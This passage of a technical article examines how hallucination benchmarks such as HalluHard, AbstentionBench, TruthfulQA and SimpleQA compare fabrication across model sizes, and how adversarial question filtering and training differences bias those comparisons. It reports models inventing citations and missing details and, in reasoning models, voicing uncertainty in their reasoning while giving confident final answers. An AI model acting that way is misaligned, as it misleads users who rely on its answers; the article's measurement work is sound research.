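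A true statement with the wrong source counts as a fabrication, so these very high rates do not mean that most of the statements were false. Under the instructions for grading legal claims, a citation fails if the year or page is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. In the research questions, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims failed the check on the source and 83.9% failed the check on support.

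The grader is also less reliable at judging support. Two postgraduates annotated more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the grader agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real but 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points in law, but they could matter for the 2.5-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano in medicine.

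Another limitation is that each model's answers partly determine what it is tested on. All the models receive the same opening questions, but the claims available to check and the follow-up questions depend on their answers. The grader skips abstentions, so the measured rate covers only attempted answers. Taking five claims from each response stops long answers from dominating, but a model that cites only well-known sources still has an easier test than one that cites obscure ones.

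HalluHard is good evidence that the more expensive models in these two lines made fewer unsupported claims. It is weaker evidence about the effect of parameter count, which neither developer publishes. GPT-5.2, a newer version of the flagship GPT-5, averaged 58.8%, which is 13.0 points lower than GPT-5. That improvement is almost exactly as large as the one from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.

Fan and colleagues ran most models at temperature zero but left OpenAI's and Google's at their defaults, so they also checked whether temperature could have affected the scores. GLM-4.7 averaged 77.1% at temperature zero, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at zero and 59.6% at 1. Scores in individual fields changed more, by as much as 4.8 points for GLM-4.7 in law, but in no consistent direction. The check mostly supports comparisons between developers, since models from the same developer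 already ran at the same kind of setting. Both models in the check are flagships, so temperature might still matter more for small ones.

### Niche facts and invented ones

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models readily make things up, or that niche details are hard to recall precisely. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues ran an experiment with 350 short questions in art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for invented artworks and papers and for real but niche ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

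The models fabricated more on the niche items and abstained more on the invented ones. According to Fan and colleagues, this is probably because a niche item leaves some traces in the training data, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. A few traces put the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where a guess has some chance of being right. Only the 200 questions on art and research allow a clean comparison, because the other three fields mix invented facts with extremely obscure ones.

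If this explanation is correct, larger models will still have a middle zone, but it will cover more obscure facts. A large model may know an artist well who is only half-familiar to a small model, and may half-know an artist the small model has never encountered. A test of moderately obscure facts would then favour the large model, and a test of extremely obscure facts could favour the small one. Testers can check for this by grouping real questions by obscurity and comparing the models within each group.

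Jung and Gonen took a more favourable view of invented items. Their PhantomBench contains more than 60,000 nonexistent terms, all derived from real concepts, and they argue that behaviour on these terms can serve as a proxy for behaviour on rare concepts. Average fabrication rates reached 86.7% in some cases, so models did not always recognise that the terms were invented. The two findings are compatible, because a term built from real concepts can resemble things the model has learned about and may prompt the same guessing as a rare concept, while the title of a wholly fictitious painting may not. How the tester invents the entities therefore affects the result as much as the decision to use invented ones.

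### Questions that no one could answer as asked

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested what models do when a definite answer would be inappropriate. The team, from Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting the background from maths and science problems so that only the final question remained. The test covers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories:

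- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions whose answer may have changed since training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, like the dog's weight
- questions that leave the user's intention unclear

The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model declined to give a definite answer. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise also counts as declining. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

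Average recall hardly changed across Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Large commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored fairly close to the smallest Llama.

If the judge misread 12% of responses of either kind from every model, a true gap of 10 points would still appear as about 8. A more serious concern is that the flat line is an average over 20 datasets, which can hide opposite trends, as in the mixture example. The relation between accuracy and abstention shows signs of this. More accurate models abstained more when they should on maths problems with missing information, but abstained less on questions whose answers had changed since training. Kirichenko and colleagues have good evidence that size did not improve abstention in general within Llama 3.1, but it may still have affected abstention on some kinds of question.

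A model can also fail to abstain without fabricating. It may give a firm opinion on a moral dilemma without stating a false fact, whereas inventing a weight for the dog is fabrication. To turn these results into fabrication rates, a tester would have to read the definite answers and separate those that invent details from those that are only overconfident.

Size may have helped so little because models could often detect the problem but did not act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without a significant loss of precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable, yet do not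 explicitly abstain. If smaller models can already recognise a bad question, extra parameters may add little until training teaches the models to use that ability.

Training strongly affects how often a model abstains. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and some of their answers invented the missing context. But in 2026, Fan and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on niche facts, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. Reasoning therefore doesn't make all current models worse at abstaining, and the finding on size needs a new test before it can be applied to them.

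### Questions about supplied documents

A model can get a question about a document wrong by misreading the text or by making up something that isn't in it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) and Roig's study of 172 billion tokens both measure these errors separately. The first tests reading, which it calls grounding, with questions whose answer is in a single document. It tests fabrication with questions about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. A third score, faithfulness, combines the two.

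The combined score can be misleading by itself because it doesn't separate misreading from fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 scored 94.7% on faithfulness and fabricated nothing, so all its errors were reading errors. Another model could get the same combined score by reading perfectly but inventing answers about absent entities. All three scores exclude questions that require a total or a count across documents, since a wrong total might come from bad arithmetic.

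Small models can do very badly when the requested information is missing. AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination*, from an industry-analysis site, describes 204 questions about figures that the supplied text does not contain. With the relevant article in the middle of the text, GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 100% and GPT-5.4-mini to 33.8%. With the article at the end, the results were 97.1% and 27.9%. The two models also differ in version, so size may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's models showed no consistent order by tier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the higher-tier Claude Opus 4.8 with the article in the middle, 82.4% to 76.5%, but lost with it at the end, 63.2% to 85.3%. The percentages fit about 68 questions per position, so Sonnet's lead in the middle position would be about four questions.

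Document tests can also become too easy to reveal differences between models. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they fabricate when summarising documents, replaced its original dataset after newer models clustered at the top of the ranking. If larger models fabricate about as often as smaller ones on such a test, the reason may only be that the test is too easy for all of them.

Giving a model web search makes a test of stored knowledge more like a document test. On HalluHard, search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. On the research questions, it reduced the model's failures on the source itself from 38.6% to 7.0%, and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning improved similarly on sources, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A comparison of sizes with search switched on is therefore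 weak evidence of how the models would perform without it.

### Holding knowledge constant

To find out whether a larger model is less likely to guess when it lacks an answer, and not just more likely to have the answer, the tester needs questions on subjects that both models have learned equally little about.

Asking about invented entities is the simplest way to test for fabrication, because no model can have learned facts about something that doesn't exist. *HalluLens* (2025) has two language models make up names of businesses, events and products, and a third combine them. It then removes any name that turns up in a web search. Its main score, the false acceptance rate, is the share of invented entities on which the tested model fails to abstain.

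The weakness of questions about invented names is that a model may recognise the names as invented. *HalluLens* notes that models often recognise that entities they generated do not exist. A model that made up the names could have an advantage in the comparison, so the names should come from models outside it. Even then, a model with a low fabrication rate may just be good at spotting odd names, and could still guess freely about real but unfamiliar people, as the niche questions in HalluHard suggest. Checking that an entity does not exist is also imperfect, because a search can miss an obscure entity, and someone may later publish a software package under an invented name.

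The alternative is to use real questions that each model has repeatedly failed to answer. A tester could ask a model every question 20 times at a normal temperature, forbidding abstention so that the model can't decline questions it could answer, and keep the questions it never gets right. Greedy decoding would not work for this screening because it would give much the same answer all 20 times. The tester would then ask the remaining questions again with abstention allowed, and count fabrications only in the new answers.

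This method works with realistic questions, but it can't prove that a model doesn't know an answer. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to 8%. The opposite error occurs when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses among ten equally likely options will be right at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it knows the answer. Questions with many possible answers, such as full names or exact dates, reduce this problem.

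Questions about events after a model's training data ends need less screening, but the events must be late enough for every model being compared. GPT-5-nano's data ends in May 2024 and GPT-5's in September 2024, so an event in July 2024 could be covered by GPT-5's data but not by GPT-5-nano's. Questions whose answers change over time are also harder to score, because a model that names last year's champion is giving an outdated answer and may not be inventing anything.

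Screening also leaves each model with a different set of questions. The tester can avoid this by keeping only the questions that both models failed, but this makes the test harder and less typical. Even then, the large model may have learned more about a question's subject, and this partial knowledge could lead it to guess more often.

Testing the same pair of models with both methods helps separate these explanations. If the large model fabricates more on real questions that both models failed, but not on questions about invented entities, partial knowledge is the more likely cause. If it fabricates more on both, it probably has a stronger general tendency to answer.

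## What happens when questions are filtered against one model

Testers often make a test harder by trying candidate questions on a model, called the target model, and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. Dropping easy questions can help a test separate strong models. But if the target is also one of the models being compared, the comparison is unfair to it, because the questions it answered correctly have been removed.

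Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 450, each is the only one right on another 150, and both fail on 250. The tester makes one of them the target and drops the 600 questions it got right. Of the 400 that remain, the target got none right and the other model got 150, or 37.5%. If neither model ever abstains, the overall fabrication rate is now 100% for the target and 62.5% for the other model, although both rates were 40% on the original questions.

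The size of this gap depends on how far the models' errors overlap. In every row below, both models answer 600 of the original 1,000 questions correctly:

| Original questions both answer correctly | Target's score after filtering | Other model's score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% |
| 540 | 0% | 15% |
| 450 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 360 | 0% | 60% |
| 200 | 0% | 100% |

If the two models' errors are independent, they share 360 correct answers (60% of 600), and the filter leaves the other model's score at 60%. Models with similar training usually share more errors, and so more correct answers. A close relative of the target might share 540 correct answers with it and score 15%, while an equally accurate model from another developer might share 450 and score 37.5%. The filter therefore lowers the scores of the target's relatives too, even if nobody tried the questions on them during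 filtering.

Filtering against a large model can also reverse a real effect of size. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a large model answers 600 correctly and a smaller one answers 400, with 350 in common. The large model leads by 20 percentage points. If the tester removes the 600 questions it answered correctly, it scores zero on the remaining 400, while the smaller model gets 50 right and leads by 12.5 points.

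These examples assume that a model that fails a question once will fail it again. If a model instead had a 60% chance of getting any question right, its failures would be due to chance, and it would score 60% on a second attempt at the questions it had failed. A filter penalises the target only to the extent that its failures repeat. With greedy decoding in both the filter and the test, almost all of them do.

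### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 from 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested their first candidate questions on GPT-3-175B, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, sampling several answers to each at temperatures above zero. They discarded the questions that the model consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write 380 more questions, which they did not test on it. Their main results combine the 437 filtered and 380 unfiltered questions.

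In the main test, each model gave a single answer to each question by greedy decoding. A question could pass the filter because GPT-3-175B sometimes failed it at a higher temperature, even if the model's greedy answer was correct. The filter was therefore less strict than the one in the example, and GPT-3-175B could score above zero.

The questions target imitative falsehoods, Lin and colleagues' term for false statements that a model produces because they are likely in its training text. Suppose that 60% of the text answering the mirror question says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives that answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, and every time under greedy decoding. A model that has learned it badly may say something vague instead. Larger models learn their training text better, so they should make more false statements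 on such questions, a pattern Lin and colleagues call inverse scaling.

A fabricated birthday has a different cause, which is that the model has not learned the date. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) classes most hallucinations as non-imitative falsehoods, which arise when a model fails to learn its training text well enough. Larger models should produce fewer of these, so a TruthfulQA result provides little evidence about invented birthdays or citations.

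The table below gives the results for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a set of GPT-3 variants trained on different text. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | False share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 80% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 78% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 80% |
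| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo/J 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo/J 1.3B | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 78% |
| GPT-Neo/J 2.7B | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 72% |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 80% |

Lin and colleagues describe the largest GPT-Neo/J model as 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The drop is 17 percentage points, from 43.6% for the smaller model to 26.8% for the larger, or 39% in relative terms. The models' nominal sizes, 125 million and 6 billion parameters, differ by a factor of 48. Truthfulness also fell from the smallest to the largest model in the other two families, from 35.4% to 29.3% in GPT-2 and from 58.0% to 54.0% in UnifiedQA, which had extra training in answering questions.

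This test counts abstentions and uninformative remarks as truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models gave many more uninformative answers, which accounts for most of the trend of larger models scoring as less truthful. Among informative answers, the share that were false stayed at about 80% from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, and fell from 84% to 70% from the smallest UnifiedQA to the largest.

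The larger models made false statements in answer to more of the questions, so their overall fabrication rate was higher. When only informative answers count as attempts, the fabrication rate among attempts varied little with size in GPT-3 and was lower for larger models in UnifiedQA. The small models were not necessarily more cautious, since many of their answers that contained no false statements were irrelevant or circular.

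The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. When a prompt told GPT-3-175B to avoid common myths and to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its truthfulness rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. According to Nakano and colleagues, the model replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions under this prompt. The human participant gave truthful answers to 94% of questions, and answers that were both truthful and informative to 87%.

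### Did the filter produce the trend?

Lin and colleagues recognised that their questions might exploit quirks of GPT-3-175B, such as trouble with an unusual sentence structure, and gave three pieces of evidence against this explanation.

They first pointed out that GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline with size, although they had not filtered questions against it. A quirk of one model would probably not appear in another family. But GPT-Neo/J is closely related to GPT-3, and its largest model may well make more of the target's mistakes than its smallest does. In that case, the filter would bias the results against the larger GPT-Neo/J models too.

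Errors overlapped across model families. The largest GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA models all gave false, informative answers to the same 25.2% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, each model's error rate implies that all four would have given such answers to about 18% of the questions. The excess could come from misconceptions that all four had learned, as Lin and colleagues believe, or from some questions being harder than others.

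TruthfulQA's second argument rests on control questions, made by changing one to three words of the originals. For example, "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. In every model family, larger models did better than smaller ones on the controls, so the form of the questions did not cause their wrong answers on the originals. However, the controls don't involve a misconception, and they were not filtered by whether GPT-3-175B failed them. Either difference could explain the improvement.

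Finally, they reworded the questions, and the scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on particular wordings. It can't rule out an effect of the filter, because a reworded question still asks about a subject on which the target model failed.

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix where Lin and colleagues separate the filtered and unfiltered questions. They give an average truth score, from 0 to 1, for all questions and for the unfiltered ones. The filtered scores below are calculated from those two averages.

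| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3 175B (target) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-Neo/J 125M | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo/J 1.3B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo/J 2.7B | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The target model scored half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a bigger gap than for any other model in the table. From GPT-3 6.7B to 175B, the score fell by about 7 points on the filtered questions and rose by about 3 on the unfiltered ones. With 380 questions, that rise is too small to distinguish from no change. The last step of GPT-3's decline therefore seems to come from the filter.

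The filter does not explain the whole trend. On the unfiltered questions, the three larger GPT-3 models all scored lower than the smallest, and GPT-Neo/J fell by about 10 points from its smallest model to its largest, compared with 15 on the filtered questions. The unfiltered questions were not tested on the target model, but they may still be biased against it and its relatives, because their writers had just been learning what it got wrong.

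*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) later found the same split within GPT-2. It used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and treated the answer a model gave the highest probability as the model's choice. On the filtered questions, accuracy fell from 41% for the smallest GPT-2 to 33% for the largest. On the unfiltered ones, it fell from 44% to 41%, with the entire decline occurring between the two smallest models.

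The same analysis also tried dividing each answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question, then choosing the answer with the highest ratio. This favours answers that the question makes more likely over answers that are common anyway. Under this rule, the largest GPT-2 scored about as well as the smallest on both the filtered questions (49% against 50%) and the unfiltered ones (55% against 53%). GPT-2's decline with size therefore depended partly on the rule for choosing an answer.

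Lin and colleagues also checked whether greedy decoding caused the trend. They sampled answers from GPT-3 models at temperature 1, once taking a single random answer per question and once drawing 20 answers and keeping the one with the highest log-probability per token. An automatic grader, which had agreed with human judgements on 90–96% of answers, still rated the larger models as less truthful, so greedy decoding is an unlikely cause. The check used the same questions as the main test, so it can't show whether the filter contributed to the trend.

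Given this evidence, odd wording is unlikely to explain the decline, which is real, although the filter exaggerated its size. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning rather than its form.

### Later models and the end of the trend

Within months, larger models were doing better on TruthfulQA. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a family of DeepMind models with up to 280 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so comparing them is a cleaner test of size than most. TruthfulQA scores improved from the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the largest, which was the first model to do significantly better than random guessing on the multiple-choice version.

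The Gopher paper also says that filtering against GPT-3-175B will naturally lower that model's score, but it describes the decline as consistent across GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 as well. The paper's own result does not show whether the filter caused part of that decline, because Gopher differed in other ways besides not being the filter's target. It was trained on different text and tested in a different format, in which it saw all the possible answers before choosing one, whereas Lin and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer separately.

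WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, also reversed the trend. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose with size, while GPT-3's did not under either of two prompts. But the larger WebGPT models also had more chances to produce a good answer. Nakano and colleagues drew several answers from each model and kept the one that a separate model scored highest. They drew 4 answers from the model with 760 million parameters, 16 from the one with 13 billion and 64 from the one with 175 billion.

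In an update, Lin and colleagues collected multiple-choice results for Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic, and found that all three improved with size among the largest models, but slowly. By straight-line extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, against 95% for people. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions again did worse.

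Inverse scaling has also been a poor guide to how larger models perform on other tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and most of its tasks did not involve fabrication. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of them, and on six the scores fell with size and then recovered. When the prompt included one worked example, scores on every task with inverse scaling either followed this U shape or stayed flat.

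A possible reason is that some tasks contain an easier, misleading task. A medium-sized model learns to do the misleading task and gets worse, and a larger one learns to ignore it. However, larger models don't always recover. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest, reports the opposite pattern for prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the model should not follow. Performance improved with size at first and then declined. A trend over three or four sizes, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about the next size up.

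Newer models may also have learned TruthfulQA's questions and answers during training, since these have been public since 2021. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tested this by writing new questions to match those in the Misconceptions category. In one of several checks of the match, people shown two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

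Haimes and colleagues could not write new filtered questions because the GPT-3 model used to select the originals was no longer available, so they used only the unfiltered questions. They also found that two GPT-3 models that were still available, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones, as one would expect of models related to the one used for filtering.

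TruthfulQA is mostly of historical interest for models released in 2025 and 2026, because a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions rather than truthfulness. The replacement questions are dependable only for models whose training data ends before January 2024, when parts of them appeared online. The training data for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano ends later. If larger models memorize more of a public test, size would also look more helpful than it is, which is the opposite of the filter's effect.

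### SimpleQA

OpenAI also filtered questions, as TruthfulQA's creators had, when it built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions with short answers that should not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Human trainers wrote each question, looked at four answers to it from OpenAI models, and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and it stayed in the test only if the two trainers agreed.

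For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Suppose each version has the same chance *p* of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. The question survives with probability 1 − *p*⁴, which is 94% if *p* is 50%, 34% if *p* is 90%, and 4% if *p* is 99%. The filter therefore removes most questions that GPT-4 almost always gets right but keeps many that it usually gets right. Late in the process, Wei and colleagues replaced one GPT-4 version with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would include some easier questions and distinguish between smaller models. If GPT-3.5 has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the three GPT-4 versions each have a 90% chance, the question survives with probability 64% instead of 34%.

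The effect of such a lenient filter on a comparison of sizes is hard to predict. It mostly removes questions that are easy for both a large and a small model, which can leave the gap between them intact or widen it. A strict filter against the large model also removes the questions that only that model can answer, which narrows or reverses the gap.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the test was hard for both. These scores don't show whether the filter put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1.0%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%. This gap may exist because the filter lowered GPT-4o's score or because Claude declined the harder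 questions.

SimpleQA also gives opposite answers about size in two product lines. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Overall fabrication rate | Rate among attempts | Rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 77% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61% | 48% |
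| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% | 98% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models perform better, and the larger models were more accurate in both the Claude 3 and OpenAI lines. But Opus, the top Claude 3 model, fabricated on almost twice as many questions as Haiku, the cheapest, because it attempted far more of them. GPT-4o fabricated on a third fewer questions than GPT-4o-mini. The filter can't explain this contrast, because it targeted OpenAI models, and the larger OpenAI model had the lower overall fabrication rate.

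Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers have problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces the original test to 1,000 questions, correcting faulty answers, removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy among attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. The corrected answers make the results more reliable, but the questions still carry any bias from the original selection against GPT-4.

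Filtering makes faulty reference answers more common, especially when the target is strong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, so a model that gives the true answer gets no credit. If the target answers 60% of the other 970 correctly, the filter keeps the 388 that the target missed and all 30 faulty questions, which then make up 7% of the test. If the target answers 90% correctly, they make up 24%.

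### Stronger targets and several targets

The most systematic study of these effects, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used older and smaller models. The researchers filtered four language-understanding tests separately against each of 18 models, which had 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representations of the questions, drops the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. The researchers then compared all 18 models on each filtered test.

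Filtering against a stronger model lowered every model's scores. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have scored about 33%. All the models then scored within about 10 points of each other, so a few questions could change their order, and the rankings varied with which model the questions were filtered against. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though their exact order changed.

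Filtering hurt the target model most. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test against a model and then ranked a separately trained copy of it, the copy's rank usually fell several places and never rose. They saw signs of the same effect in tests where people wrote questions to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large, the target for two rounds of a test called ANLI, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance.

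Filtering against stronger models also left more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues warn that simple accuracy is a poor measure for these questions, because it treats the majority's label as the only right answer. Their models classified text rather than generating it, so the effects may differ in size in tests of fabrication. The reason for the target model's disadvantage still applies, because it follows from how the questions were selected.

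Using several strong models as targets spreads the disadvantage, but the outcome depends on the rule for keeping a question. Suppose two strong models answer 800 and 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 650 in common:

| Rule for keeping a question | Questions kept | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Both models fail it | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| At least one model fails it | 350 | 43% | 14% |

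Keeping only the questions that both models fail erases the difference between them. A third model that wasn't used to filter the questions could then score higher than both, even if it is much weaker in general. Real filters give less extreme results because answers vary between attempts, but frontier models that score equally badly on such a test may still differ a lot on ordinary questions. Keeping every question that at least one of the two models fails preserves their order and widens the gap between them. Maintainers who drop questions that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did when it revised AA-Omniscience, are also filtering, so the rule they use affects how the models compare.

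### Reducing the bias

The simplest protection is to save the dropped questions and test every model on a random sample of them too. In the first example, the model that is as accurate as the target answers 75% of the 600 dropped questions correctly and 37.5% of the 400 kept ones. Weighting these scores by 600 and 400 gives 60%, its true accuracy. The target scores 100% on the dropped questions and 0% on the kept ones, which also gives 60%.

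Separately written control questions serve a similar purpose if their writers have not studied the target model's mistakes. TruthfulQA's 380 unfiltered questions only partly meet this condition. Controls should also match the filtered questions in subject and style, or differences in these could be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

Filtering against a model outside the comparison avoids the most obvious unfairness, but the outside model can still resemble one of the compared models more than the other. In the example where the large model answers 600 questions correctly and the small one 400, filtering against an outside model that also answers 600 correctly leaves 400 questions. If the outside model shares 480 correct answers with the large model and 330 with the small one, the large model scores 30% on the remaining questions and the small one 17.5%. If it shares 560 with the large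 model instead, the large model scores only 10% and falls behind. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of target models, which should reduce the harm to any one model but requires running more models and would not solve the problem of questions on which people disagree.

The safest way to remove easy questions from a comparison of a few models is to drop only those that every model answers correctly. Each model then loses the same number of correct answers and no fabrications, so the models' ranking by accuracy and by overall fabrication rate stays the same. For the two equal models, this removes 450 questions and leaves each with 150 correct out of 550, or 27%.

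Whatever the filter, testers should report each model's results on the filtered and unfiltered questions separately. If a larger model fabricates more only on the filtered questions, as in the last step of GPT-3's decline on TruthfulQA, the filter is the most likely cause. If it fabricates more on both sets, as the largest GPT-Neo/J model did, testers have to look for another cause, such as the model being more willing to answer or better at recalling popular misconceptions.

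## Separating model size from training

When researchers plot fabrication against model size, the models on the chart usually differ in training as well, and a line through the points combines both effects. Suppose one developer sells small models that it has trained to abstain often, and another sells large models that it has trained to answer nearly everything:

| Developer | Parameters | Overall fabrication rate |
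|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 30% |
| A | 10 billion | 20% |
| B | 10 billion | 60% |
| B | 100 billion | 50% |

Each developer's larger model has a fabrication rate 10 percentage points lower than its smaller model's. But the best-fitting straight line through all four models' results, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

The slope of the line is *b* + *cd*, where *b* is the change in the fabrication rate from a tenfold increase in size alone, *c* is the change from switching to B's training, and *d* is the increase in the share of models with B's training per tenfold increase in size. Here *b* is −10 points, *c* is 40 points (the gap between the two 10-billion-parameter models) and *d* is 0.5, so the slope is −10 + 20, or 10 points.

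Comparing models from a single developer removes much of this problem, but the developer may still train them differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models trained in broadly the same way. Training the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, almost ten times as many as the smaller one. The larger model uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters for each token, so it probably trained on several times as much text.

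Developers also train some small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. A distilled model can learn the larger model's confident style without learning all its facts. Post-training may also differ if a developer puts more work into its flagship than into its cheap models.

Models that reason before answering can also differ in how long they reason, which users can adjust. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model scored 80.1% and the smaller one 71.5% when both used the high setting. At the low setting the larger model scored 67.1%, so a tester who ran the larger model on low and the smaller one on high could conclude that the smaller one was better.

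Separating size from training matters to anyone who wants to know whether adding parameters would reduce fabrication. Someone choosing between two finished products doesn't need to separate them, since either product reflects the combined effect of both.

### Total parameters, active parameters and undisclosed sizes

Model size can be measured by total parameters or by active parameters, the ones used to process each token. The two counts differ widely for both gpt-oss models, which are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain groups of parameters called experts, 128 per layer in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, and each token passes through only four experts per layer. The larger model has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones, and the smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times as big by total parameters but only 1.4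 times as big by active ones.

The estimate of how fast fabrication falls with model size depends heavily on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. On SimpleQA, the larger model fabricated on 78.2% of questions and the smaller on 91.4%. That 13-point gap equals a drop of 18 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 86 points per tenfold increase in active parameters.

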